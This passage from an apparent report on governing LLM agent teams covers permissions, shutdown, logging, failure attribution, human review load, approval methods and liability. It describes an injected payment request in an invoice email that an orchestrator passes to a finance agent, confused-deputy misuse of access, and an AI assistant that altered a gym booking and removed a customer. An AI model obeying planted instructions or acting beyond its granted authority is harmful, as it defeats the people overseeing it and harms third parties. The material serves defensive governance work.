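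A firm can check for this by hiding test cases among ordinary work and comparing the results with those from an obvious test. It can also do a shadow run, in which the agents process real incoming work while planners still make every decision. The firm can then compare the agents' proposed orders with what the planners ordered and what customers later bought. But the agents' orders never reach a supplier, so the firm still needs a pilot to learn how suppliers respond.

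## How can people authorise, trace and stop agents' actions?

Testing cannot rule out every failure, so a firm also has to control agents in use. It must limit what each agent may do, record enough to trace a mistake, and give people the time and authority to step in.

### How an agent uses a permission it lacks

An LLM agent can be a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the HR database asks an office agent to show all salaries. The agent fetches the figures because it has access for its administrative work.

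Hardy described the problem in 1988. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case of a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory. When a user named another protected file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote that file. The firm running the compiler could not remove its access to the directory, because the compiler needed that access to record the statistics.

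The same thing can happen between agents. Suppose the manufacturer's logistics agent is allowed to book lorries but not to pay for them. A haulier wants a deposit, so the logistics agent asks a finance agent to pay it, and the finance agent does. Reid and colleagues consider LLM agents especially prone to this because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

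An agent can also take a request from a document it reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent but doesn't mention that the user gave permission only to read. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays. It can check which agent is calling, but not whether the user agreed to a payment.

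### Narrower permissions at each step

The firm can prevent this by having its software pass on only part of a permission. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes a design in which the user's authorisation sets the purpose, the permitted operations, where data may go and how many times agents may delegate the work. Each agent can narrow these terms for the next one but never widen them. The table shows how this might work when a manager asks the procurement agent to buy steel.

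| Who receives the permission | What it allows | Spending limit | Further delegation | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | Compare suppliers and order steel | $50,000 | Two levels | Five days |
| Sourcing agent | Compare suppliers and draft an order | None to spend | One level | Four hours |
| Search agent | Read suppliers' catalogues | None to spend | Not allowed | 30 minutes |

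If a catalogue contains text asking for a deposit, the search agent cannot pay it or pass on a power to pay.

Narrowing each sub-agent's permissions does not limit what they spend in total, as when the customer-service agents together broke the compensation cap, so sub-agents that can spend money also need a shared limit. Narrow permissions also don't prevent a permitted action based on a wrong number. For example, the procurement agent was authorised to order materials for 105,000 units.

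Permissions can also go out of date during a task, as when the buyer of server hardware lowered its agent's limit too late. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking permissions again before every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. *DelegateGuard* adds cascading revocation, in which withdrawing one permission also withdraws all those derived from it. Software can make these checks quickly, but someone has to define the permissions. If they are too narrow, agents will keep stopping to ask for more, and staff may respond by granting everything.

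### Shutting down an agent and its sub-agents

When an agent stops, the sub-agents it started can keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that receives a stop signal passes it to every agent below it. A crashed orchestrator can't pass on the signal, so each sub-agent also needs a time limit, and the platform should cap how many can run at once. For example, if ten sub-agents are left running, and each takes 30 actions an hour and expires within half an hour, they can take at most 150 more actions in total.

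A sudden stop can leave work half finished. For example, steel may be on order with no lorry booked to collect it. The firm should decide in advance whether each agent will finish its current action, cancel it or hand it to a person. It can then test the shutdown in a sandbox by stopping the orchestrator halfway through a job and checking which agents are still running.

### Linking each agent to a named owner

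If five copies of the procurement agent share a login called "purchasing", the log can show that "purchasing" ordered $3.8 million of materials, but not which copy placed the order or for whom. Reid and colleagues recommend a lasting identity for each running copy, linked to a named person who oversees its configuration and behaviour. If an agent serves several departments, the log must also record which department each task was for. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also requires cryptographic proof at every step that the authority came from a person.

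The owner needs the power to change or stop the agent, or else the name on the record only tells the firm whom to blame. When an owner leaves, the firm should suspend the agent's permissions until someone else takes over. (The owner answers for the agent within the firm, and legal responsibility is a separate question.)

### When the record is incomplete

Many logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. A log might show that the procurement agent ordered materials for 105,000 units, but not whether the forecast contained that number or the agent misread it.

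*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 220 failed runs from three agent systems, asking them to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The models found the right step 30 per cent of the time with complete records, but only 17 per cent without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. A firm should therefore log the instructions, messages and tool results each agent received, although it then has to protect any private data they contain.

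### When the record is complete but hard to read

Even with a good record, skilled people take a long time to find the decisive step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent a total of 84 hours on 184 failures, or almost half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first answers. Chen and colleagues' experts, working independently, reached an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step was decisive.

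Models have improved but still miss many decisive steps. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on the 184 failures studied by Zhang and colleagues. The model first mapped which outputs influenced later ones, then checked the map against the log. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the three studies.

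| Study | Records | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly agents' outputs, best results | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete, with the option of re-running steps | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Bakish and colleagues | Teams of agents assembled by software | 71.2 | 55.2 |
| Bakish and colleagues | A team designed by people | 63.8 | 29.3 |

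The studies are not directly comparable, partly because Chen and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to each task and Bakish and colleagues did not. Bakish and colleagues also used records that lacked the agents' inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably settle at least 21 per cent of those cases from the outputs alone, so no method could be expected to score close to 100.

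A model can still shorten the search for the step that caused a failure. In the agent teams assembled by software, the map-based method picked a step within three steps of the correct one in 84 per cent of cases. An engineer could start with the steps around the method's pick and read the rest of the log only if those did not explain the failure.

Some of the disagreement is about what "decisive" means. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Chen and colleagues choose the point at which failure became inevitable, so they blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. Suppose the manufacturer adds a checking agent and it approves the forecast of 105,000. Zhang and colleagues would blame the forecasting agent, while Chen and colleagues would blame the checker. The firm should repair both. *Rethinking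 Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows a failed run to have several valid explanations.

A tool that identifies which step caused an agent's failure may also score highly by using a shortcut. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time in their tests. They used single agents in simulated customer service, and most of these agents had given up while the goal was still within reach. In those cases, the label marked the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. The researchers could confirm a decisive step by replaying the run in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the shortcut did little better than chance. A firm considering an attribution tool should ask how much it improves on always naming the last step.

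### When no single step caused the harm

Better logs cannot trace a failure to one agent if no single agent caused it. In the earlier example, three agents each add a 10 per cent safety margin, and the factory prepares for 33 per cent more than expected demand. Suppose the warehouse overflows once the excess reaches 15 per cent. Removing any one of the margins would still leave an excess of 21 per cent, so the warehouse would overflow anyway.

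If the warehouse overflows only at 25 per cent, removing any one margin would have prevented the overflow. All three agents' contributions were therefore decisive, and a rule that picks the earliest would blame the forecasting agent only because it acted first.

Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and say the firm can attribute the outcome only to the agents as a group. A complete log is still useful because it shows how the margins accumulated. But the firm has to decide beforehand who is accountable for the whole process, since the owner of each of the three agents can show that their agent worked as intended.

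### How many actions can people review?

Tracing happens after the damage, so firms also have people approve actions in advance. But agents can act faster than the people responsible can meaningfully review, a problem called oversight saturation. For example, 40 agents that each take 30 actions an hour produce 1,200 actions an hour. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take 40 people working without a break.

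If the firm reviews only the riskiest 3 per cent of the 1,200 actions each hour, reviewers have 36 to check. That takes 72 minutes of work, so it needs two people. The other 1,164 go ahead without review, so the result depends on how well the firm sorts actions by risk. Suppose six of the 1,200 actions are harmful and reviewers stop 80 per cent of the harmful ones they see.

| Share of harmful actions among the 3% flagged | Harmful actions stopped per hour | Harmful actions that get through in an eight-hour day |
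|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8 | 10 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 13 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 29 |
| 3% (no better than a random choice) | 0.1 | 47 |

Language models may not be good at telling failed agent runs from successful ones. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a Mistral model rated a failed run as more likely to have failed than a successful one only 43 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. A detector that measured the agent's internal activity was right 79 per cent of the time, but customers of closed models usually can't see that activity. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a detector should rank runs for review, not replace the review.

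It is easier to sort an agent's actions by their consequences than to predict its errors. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and referring irreversible, unusual or high-impact ones to people. The manufacturer could flag orders above $20,000, new suppliers and contracts it cannot cancel.

The reviewers should also check some unflagged actions at random. With ten checks an hour, they would find one harmful action about every five days if the sorting misses half of all harmful actions, and one about every 24 days if it misses a tenth. They would need weeks to notice if the sorting got worse.

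Reviewers who can handle the average load can also fall behind during a burst. Two people can review 60 actions an hour, which is 24 more than are usually flagged. If a bad data file triggers an extra 200 flags, they will need more than eight hours to clear the queue. The software has to hold the flagged actions or slow the agents down, because otherwise the reviewers will feel pressure to approve without looking.

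### What happens to reviewers under load

Reid and colleagues describe several ways people's attention fails. In automation bias, reviewers trust an automated result too much and stop forming their own view. Repeated approval requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex. Over time, people may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. Reid and colleagues call these effects well studied but give no rates for people who review LLM agents.

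In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (sets of code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The study does not establish why review changed.

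| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers seem to have done as much careful work as before and approved the rest without comment. The share of pull requests with written comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so about 1.7 times as many received written comments. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

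The effect on quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although a footnote gives a fall from 91 to 85 per cent. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality when review has become more lenient. Reversals are better evidence, but they miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out that quality suffered.

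The automated reviewers may have caught the problems people no longer looked for, or much of the earlier human review may have found little, but the company's figures do not show which. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending for the tools. A mistaken payment is also harder to reverse than a code change.

Evidence from other organisations on how often people review AI-assisted code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, in 224 organisations with AI projects, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect a few prolific people rather than a general loss of care. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person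 with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review.

### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

A firm can measure its reviewers' attention by planting errors in the approval queue, such as an order for ten times the usual quantity. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, the catch rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 78 to 97 per cent. The software must block any planted error that a reviewer approves. The errors should vary and resemble real ones, because reviewers soon learn to recognise a standard test.

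The results can show when reviewers have too much work. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90 per cent of planted errors when they check 18 actions an hour, but only 60 per cent when they check 30. Flagging 3 per cent of actions gives each reviewer 18 an hour. If the flagged actions include 90 per cent of the harmful ones, the reviewers stop 81 per cent of harmful actions (90% × 90%). A cautious manager might then flag 5 per cent of actions, which includes 95 per cent of the harmful ones but gives each reviewer 30 an hour. The reviewers now stop only 57 per cent of harmful actions (95% × 60%), so flagging more has made the firm less safe.

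Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long approvals wait, how much time each one gets and how often reviewers overrule the agents. When the load exceeds the limit, the firm has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The limit works only if it applies automatically, since a department with a deadline will ask for an exception. Firms should also plant errors to test how well reviewers catch them, and use the results to adjust the workload rather than to punish individuals. Reviewers who fear punishment may start rejecting anything unusual to protect their scores.

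Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a completed piece of work and asking them to reconstruct what happened and identify where someone could have intervened. Structured handoffs and a diagram of which agents exchange information make this easier.

### Authority to pause and undo

A reviewer who can approve or reject an action may still be unable to stop an agent that keeps proposing it. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools, reverse actions that have not yet taken effect and switch to manual work. Reviewers should not need permission for this from the department that benefits from the agent.

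Pausing is often worthwhile even when a reviewer who suspects an error is probably wrong. If stopping the manufacturer's four agents for an hour costs $2,000 and a tenfold forecast error costs $3.8 million, a pause that would prevent the error is worth the money when the chance of that error is above about 1 in 1,900. Managers therefore have to accept many false alarms. If they criticise a reviewer for each one, the reviewer will wait until the evidence is clear, and by then the orders may have gone out.

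Undoing an action is harder than pausing. The manufacturer can delete an order it is still holding, but once the order has gone out, it can only ask the supplier to cancel it. Rollback is therefore most useful for actions that the manufacturer has deliberately delayed. After a wrong forecast, the manufacturer also has to find everything that depended on it, which is possible only if the log links each order, schedule and booking to the forecast.

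### Keeping people able to do the work

Switching to manual work requires people who can still do it. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they stay engaged and keep the skills they need for oversight. Work cited by He and colleagues suggests that long reliance on AI can erode developers' ability to evaluate and debug code. Neither source establishes how much practice people need to keep these skills.

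The manufacturer could have its planners make one forecast in 20 themselves, including some for difficult products, before they see the agent's version. This takes planners' time, and some of their forecasts may be worse, but it lets the firm regularly compare the planners with the agent on the same products. A planned day without the agents, perhaps once a quarter, would show whether the planners can still produce all the forecasts on time. If they can't, managers will hesitate to pause the forecasting agent even when they suspect that it is wrong.

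## How should an organisation decide whether to deploy?

Tests and controls reduce risk, but somebody still has to decide whether the organisation should accept the risk that remains. Most organisations have an approval process for new systems, though it suits agents poorly.

### Why ordinary approval fits badly

Conventional risk assessment works for a payroll program but not for a general-purpose agent, because the assessor must first list everything the system will do, then judge how likely each activity is to go wrong and how much harm it would cause. Nobody can list every action a general-purpose agent might take. An agent that chooses one of 20 tools at each of five steps can use them in 3.2 million different sequences (20⁵), not counting differences in what it writes. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that testing alone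 therefore cannot give the assurance that safety-critical uses require.

Reid and colleagues describe two usual results. Assessors may refuse to approve behaviour they cannot predict, so the agent stays experimental. Or the firm restricts the agent until an ordinary assessment can cover everything it may do, which mostly leaves routine tasks. For example, assessors could easily approve a procurement agent that only reorders fixed quantities from three suppliers, but it could not look for a cheaper supplier or respond to a shortage, which was the reason for using an agent instead of a fixed workflow.

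Reid and colleagues do not count how often either result occurs. They take their account of conventional approval from a blog, *Hi, I'm Quinton*, by Quinton Anderson, one of the ten practitioners they consulted. Interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) provide separate examples of narrow scope, including several safety-critical organisations that deliberately limited AI to completing code within components people had defined. Another organisation gave agents wide authority to modernise old software but left high-stakes system design decisions to people. A firm can copy the second approach by restricting particular decisions instead of the whole agent.

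### Five tools and the evidence they need

The table compares five tools for making the decision. A firm can combine them.

| Tool | Question it helps to answer | Evidence it needs | Does it need a likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Which known failures matter most? | A list of failures, each with a likelihood and an impact | Yes |
| Autonomy levels | Which controls suit this much independence? | What the agent can do and who acts on its output | No |
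| Staged authorisation | Is the agent ready for more authority? | Results from a smaller or safer stage | Partly, but the firm collects data as it goes |
| Loss limit | How much can one error cost? | Proof that the limit holds and that staff find errors in time | Not for the size of a single loss |
| Safety case | Is there a sound argument for this use? | Support for each claim and a search for reasons it may be wrong | Only if the claim is about a failure rate |

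### Risk registers turn guesses into scores

To fill in a risk register, staff describe each way the system could fail, score its likelihood and impact (often from 1 to 5), multiply the two scores and deal with the highest results first. This is quick, and staff can name an owner for each entry.

Without a failure record, a guess about likelihood can decide the outcome. Suppose the manufacturer multiplies likelihood by impact and requires extra controls for any score of 10 or more, and a tenfold forecast error has an impact of 5. If an assessor calls the error "rare" (1), it scores 5 and needs no extra controls, but if the assessor calls it "possible" (3), it scores 15 and does. Multiplying also gives a weekly nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a rare disaster (1 × 5).

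The manufacturer can reduce the guesswork by entering the upper bound from its tests instead of a word such as "rare". *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a wider approval method in which the register also records the assumptions behind each estimate and treats a chain of consequences as one scenario. The misread chart, the unneeded materials and the wasted overtime would then share one entry. If three departments each recorded their own part, the register might show three modest risks instead of one large one. Cuneo and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional bank but have not tested it in real decisions.

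### Autonomy levels can overlook the other agents

In May 2026 the research firm Gartner proposed four levels of agent autonomy, according to IT-Online. At the lowest level, agents only read data and show the results to the person who asked. At the second, they make recommendations, which people review and carry out. At the third, they act only after a person approves each action. At the highest, they act alone within set limits, and people review exceptions. The controls increase with the level, from access limits and usage logs at the lowest to continuous monitoring and automatic halts at the highest.

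A firm can use such levels without knowing any failure rate, and it can approve a simple summarising tool without the checks that a payment agent needs. But the levels can mislead if the firm rates its agents one at a time. Rated alone, the forecasting agent looks like an adviser, because it only reads reports and recommends a number. That rating was accurate while planners placed the orders, but once the procurement agent orders directly from the forecast, nobody reviews the recommendation, and a misread chart can cost $3.8 million. The manufacturer should rate the forecasting agent by the most independent action that any other agent takes based on its output.

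Cuneo and colleagues use five similar levels but assign them to individual actions rather than whole agents. They also stress that a level does not measure risk. In their method, a separate "operating envelope" sets the agent's permissions and covers its simultaneous actions and total exposure.

### Staged authorisation produces its own evidence

In staged authorisation, a firm gives an agent little authority at first, decides in advance which results would justify more, and reviews at each step whether to grant it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends basing each step on demonstrated reliability rather than on an assumption that the agent is ready. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) adds that a firm should show that its identity and governance controls work at low stakes before it gives agents more autonomy.

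This approach suits a firm without a failure record because it starts to build one. Its results can mislead when the next stage differs in kind from the last. A thousand correct orders for $500 of packaging are little evidence that an agent can handle a $400,000 steel contract, where the supplier negotiates and mistakes are harder to undo. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) does not let evidence from one deployment count towards another. A firm that applied this rule to every stage could never use its earlier results. A more practical rule is to list what will change at the next stage and collect new evidence on those points.

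### Limiting the largest possible loss

A loss limit is useful even when nobody can estimate how likely an error is. The largest direct loss from one error is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before staff stop the error. If the procurement agent can commit at most $50,000 a day, and staff find and stop any error within two days, the direct loss from one error is at most $100,000, however common such errors are. At $50,000 a day, the agent would need 76 days to buy the $3.8 million of materials in the earlier example.

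The limit also makes the approval decision easier. The forecasting agent saves $200,000 a year, so the firm comes out ahead on direct losses unless it loses the maximum amount more than twice a year. A few months of work could reveal errors that frequent, but confirming that a $15 million error was rare enough would take more than two centuries of weekly forecasts.

These figures depend on several assumptions, and the manufacturer has to test each one:

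- **The cap covers all the agents together.** If the procurement, production and logistics agents each had their own $50,000 limit, they could commit $300,000 in two days. The software also has to count the full value of a commitment. A contract for $50,000 a month for a year uses $600,000, not $50,000.
- **Two days means 48 hours.** An error that starts late on Monday and ends late on Wednesday can use three daily allowances, or $150,000, unless the cap applies to any 24-hour period. If nobody checks orders at weekends, the agents must stop ordering then too.
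- **Detection works.** If staff overlook one error in ten, that error can run for weeks, and its likelihood matters again. The software could stop all ordering unless someone has compared the previous day's orders with stock and sales. A forgotten check would then cause a delay instead of a loss, though a careless check could still miss the error.
- **Indirect harm is small.** A spending cap does not limit the damage from ordering too little. If an agent reads 10,500 units as 10.5, it spends almost nothing, but the factory may run out of materials. If an idle factory costs $80,000 a day, two idle days cost more than the maximum direct loss.

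The cap applies to each error, so the firm also needs a rule for repeated errors, such as suspending the agents after the first maximum loss. The cap also has to leave room for normal work. The product in the example needs about $32,000 of materials a week (10,500 units a quarter at $40 each). Weekly orders fit under the cap, but a person would have to approve a single $420,000 order for the whole quarter.

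### A short safety case for the same system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The people who write it make a precise claim, divide it into parts, attach evidence to each part and look for anything that could make the claim false. The decision-maker can then see which assumption matters most. The work can be extensive. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) mentions that a safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 supporting documents.

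A small system with a loss limit needs much less evidence. The manufacturer cannot support a claim that serious errors are extremely rare, so it could instead claim that, for the next six months, no single error by the four agents will directly cost it more than $100,000 or stop the factory. The table outlines the case for this claim, using invented test results.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | What could make it false | Approval ends if |
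|---|---|---|---|
| The agents together commit at most $50,000 in any 24 hours | The purchasing software blocked all 200 attempts to exceed the cap, including split and simultaneous orders | An agent orders by another route, such as an email to a supplier | Anyone finds an order outside the software |
| Staff stop any error within 48 hours | Staff found all 60 planted errors in time, and ordering stops if nobody does the daily check | Real errors are harder to spot than planted ones | Staff take longer than 48 hours to find a real or planted error |
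| An order that is too small does not stop the factory | Stock covers ten days, and suppliers deliver within five | A supplier is late, or the stock records are wrong | Stock falls below seven days' use |

The weakest assumption is that staff will find every error in time. Even if they catch 60 errors out of 60, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share they miss is about 5 per cent. An error that ran for ten days could cost $500,000, so whoever approves the deployment should also consider whether the firm could bear that loss.

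A well-organised safety case can still hide weak evidence. The planted-error test and the daily check depend on the same staff and the same sales data, so they are not independent safeguards. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that a document written in a hurry or by AI may look coherent even though nobody properly understands the system (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, 2026). Their example is a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for its products. They questioned the plan for shutting the agent down, partly because of the delay between detecting a problem and responding, and partly because a shutdown would not fix faulty code in robots already shipped. The manufacturer has a similar problem with materials that suppliers have already sent.

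Barrett and colleagues add that developers of the most advanced models do not currently give customers a safety case for the model itself. The manufacturer therefore has to base its argument mainly on limits it can enforce and test.

### Who signs, who can stop the system and when to decide again

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* has senior leaders decide how much risk to accept, while AI governance officers run the process. At the manufacturer, the chief operating officer could sign off, having authority over every department that would bear the loss. The sales department should not, because it keeps the savings and would bear little of the damage. Someone outside the team that built the agents should review the evidence first because, as Anderson argues in *From Model Risk to Agent Risk*, the case for an agent is weak if only its builders have checked the controls.

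Barrett and colleagues suggest testing whether the person who signs can explain the argument, predict what the system would do, challenge the evidence and say what they do not understand. For example, a reviewer might ask the chief operating officer what happens if the planner who does the daily check is ill. Barrett and colleagues have designed such tests but not yet tried them.

Stopping the agents should require less authority than starting them. Any planner on duty could pause them, but only the chief operating officer could approve a restart or a higher limit. Cuneo and colleagues similarly let staff narrow or suspend an agent's activity as a protective response but require a new decision for any expansion.

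*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent keep its authority only while current evidence justifies it. This does not mean repeating every test after every change. Cuneo and colleagues propose a targeted reassessment, which might work like this at the manufacturer:

| Change | What to reassess | What the firm can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
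| A new version of the forecasting model | Chart reading, forecast errors and how the other agents respond | Tests of the spending cap |
| A new link to a finance agent that pays deposits | Permissions and whether the cap includes deposits | Tests of chart reading |
| A new product with no sales history | The range check and the stock level | Tests of the spending cap |
| A higher spending cap | The largest loss and how quickly staff must find errors | Tests of chart reading |

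These triggers work only if the chief operating officer hears about the change. IT might connect its agent to HR's records without HR changing anything, as in the hiring example. The firm could have its access software block any new connection between agents until the approval record includes it. An expiry date on each approval would give the firm another chance to catch changes nobody reported.

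### Caution and the cost of delay

Some managers would not deploy agents until the firm has shown that they are safe. Others reply that while the firm waits, it forgoes the savings and its existing process keeps making errors.

The decision depends largely on whether the firm can limit and reverse the harm. If the manufacturer has a reliable spending cap and enough stock, a three-month trial risks a known amount and produces evidence that waiting would not. The case for precaution is stronger when an agent could injure someone or expose medical records. Money cannot fully repair that harm, and the people who suffer it may have had no say in the decision.

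Waiting also makes more sense when the firm knows what it is waiting for. For example, it might wait four weeks for the results of a chart-reading test that could change the decision. A manager who asks to wait "until the technology matures" has set no end date and should name the evidence that would settle the decision.

### Strict rules and unapproved agents

Gartner analyst Shiva Varma, quoted by IT-Online, argues that too many restrictions on simple agents slow delivery and drive "shadow development", in which staff build agents without approval. A strict rule could therefore leave the firm with more agents it does not know about. Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40 per cent of enterprises will demote or withdraw autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident.

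These are a consultancy's views, and the article gives no data to support them. Varma warns equally against placing too few restrictions on more autonomous agents, so the views don't support loose rules in general. A firm can check whether tightening a rule increases unapproved use by comparing its network traffic to AI services with its list of approved agents, before and after the change. If unapproved use rises, a quick approval route for read-only agents may help, as long as no other agent acts on their output.

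### Can an agent serve a probation?

Reid and colleagues consider treating an agent like an apprentice, who earns wider duties through a record of good work. They note the main objection, that nobody can punish an agent or hold it accountable for what it does. Employees sometimes avoid actions that the rules allow, because those actions would be unprofessional or could damage their careers. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* points out that agents do not respond to such pressures as people do.

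The firm can still collect evidence over time, as it does in staged authorisation. But a named person has to answer for the results, and the firm has to enforce limits on the agent because the threat of dismissal cannot restrain it. An agent's record is also a weaker guide than an employee's, because success with small orders does not show that the agent would flag a huge one. The vendor can replace the model behind the agent, and the firm may run fifty copies that share the same flaw.

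Reid and colleagues also suggest approving an agent's plans instead of the agent itself. The procurement agent could submit its orders for the week, a person could approve them, and software could block anything else. The assessor would then judge one list instead of everything the agent might do. This takes a reviewer's time every week, and the reviewer would need the sales data to spot a plan based on a wrong forecast.

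### When success makes approval lax

After months without trouble, managers may give an agent more authority than the evidence supports. An agent with a 20 per cent yearly chance of a serious error still has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through a quarter without one, and a 64 per cent chance of getting through two years. If the manufacturer doubled the $50,000 daily cap after every quarter without a serious error, this unreliable agent would probably have a cap of $12.8 million after two years.

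Cuneo and colleagues add that a lack of incidents is informative only if the firm would have detected a failure. There is little direct evidence on whether past success makes people approve LLM agents too easily. Human review declined at the software company that He and colleagues studied, but its reviewers also had twice as much work.

The manufacturer can protect itself by setting the conditions for giving the agents more authority before each stage begins. These conditions could be based on the share of planted errors that staff caught and the number of forecasts they had to correct. Each approval could expire after six months and be reviewed by someone who took no part in the original decision. A manager who wants to raise the cap to $100,000 a day would then have to show that the firm could bear a $200,000 mistake, no matter how long the agents have run without one.

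## What can law, standards, insurance and incident reporting add?

A spending cap protects the manufacturer, but not a customer who acts on an agent's wrong answer. A firm has little financial reason to prevent losses that fall on outsiders, just as a department has little reason to prevent losses that fall on other departments. Law can change this by making the firm pay, standards by describing careful practice, insurance by covering part of the loss for a premium, and incident reporting by passing on what other firms have learned.

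| Tool | What it asks of the deploying organisation | Does it cover interaction between agents? | Does it need past failure data? | Effect on the incentive to take care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Reasonable care, and compensation if care was lacking | Indirectly, through the harm that results | No, but the victim must prove the cause | Strong if victims notice the harm and claim |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Oversight, monitoring, logs and incident reports | Mostly one system at a time | No | Fines, from December 2027 at the earliest |
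| Guidance | Nothing binding | Yes, in the newest documents | No | Weak, unless courts or customers treat it as the norm |
| Certification | Passing an audit or a set of tests | Only if the tests include connected agents | No | Depends on whether customers or insurers demand it |
| Insurance | A premium, disclosure and policy conditions | Only if the wording and the price allow for it | Yes, for accurate pricing | Can strengthen or weaken care |
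| Incident reporting | Time, and an admission of failure | Only if the report asks about it | No, it supplies the data | Small by itself, but it improves the other tools |

### A chatbot's wrong answer

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

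Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, when it was part of the airline's website. It added that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

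The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a modest precedent. Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, and Business Law Today points out that it came from a tribunal, not a court. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not consider how much care a firm must take over an LLM agent. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never produced, and a defendant that did produce its terms might fare better.

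Because the test is reasonable care, a firm's records matter. A firm that tested its agents together and corrected the faults it found would probably have a better defence than one that tested each agent alone. The number of agents behind an answer should make little difference to the customer's claim. If a pricing agent had passed a wrong fare to Air Canada's chatbot, that fare would still have appeared on the airline's website.

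Other kinds of harm fit this claim less well. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, describes an ABC News report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. That customer had not relied on any statement by the assistant, so a claim for compensation would need a different legal basis. It might also be unclear whether to claim against the assistant's user, its developer or the gym.

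Two American lawsuits concern other parties in the chain. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in July 2024 that a supplier of applicant-screening software could face discrimination claims as the legal agent of the employers using it. The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the software had discriminated. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that the shopping agent in Perplexity's browser entered customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself. That dispute concerns access to a website and does not address who pays when two firms' agents cause a loss together.

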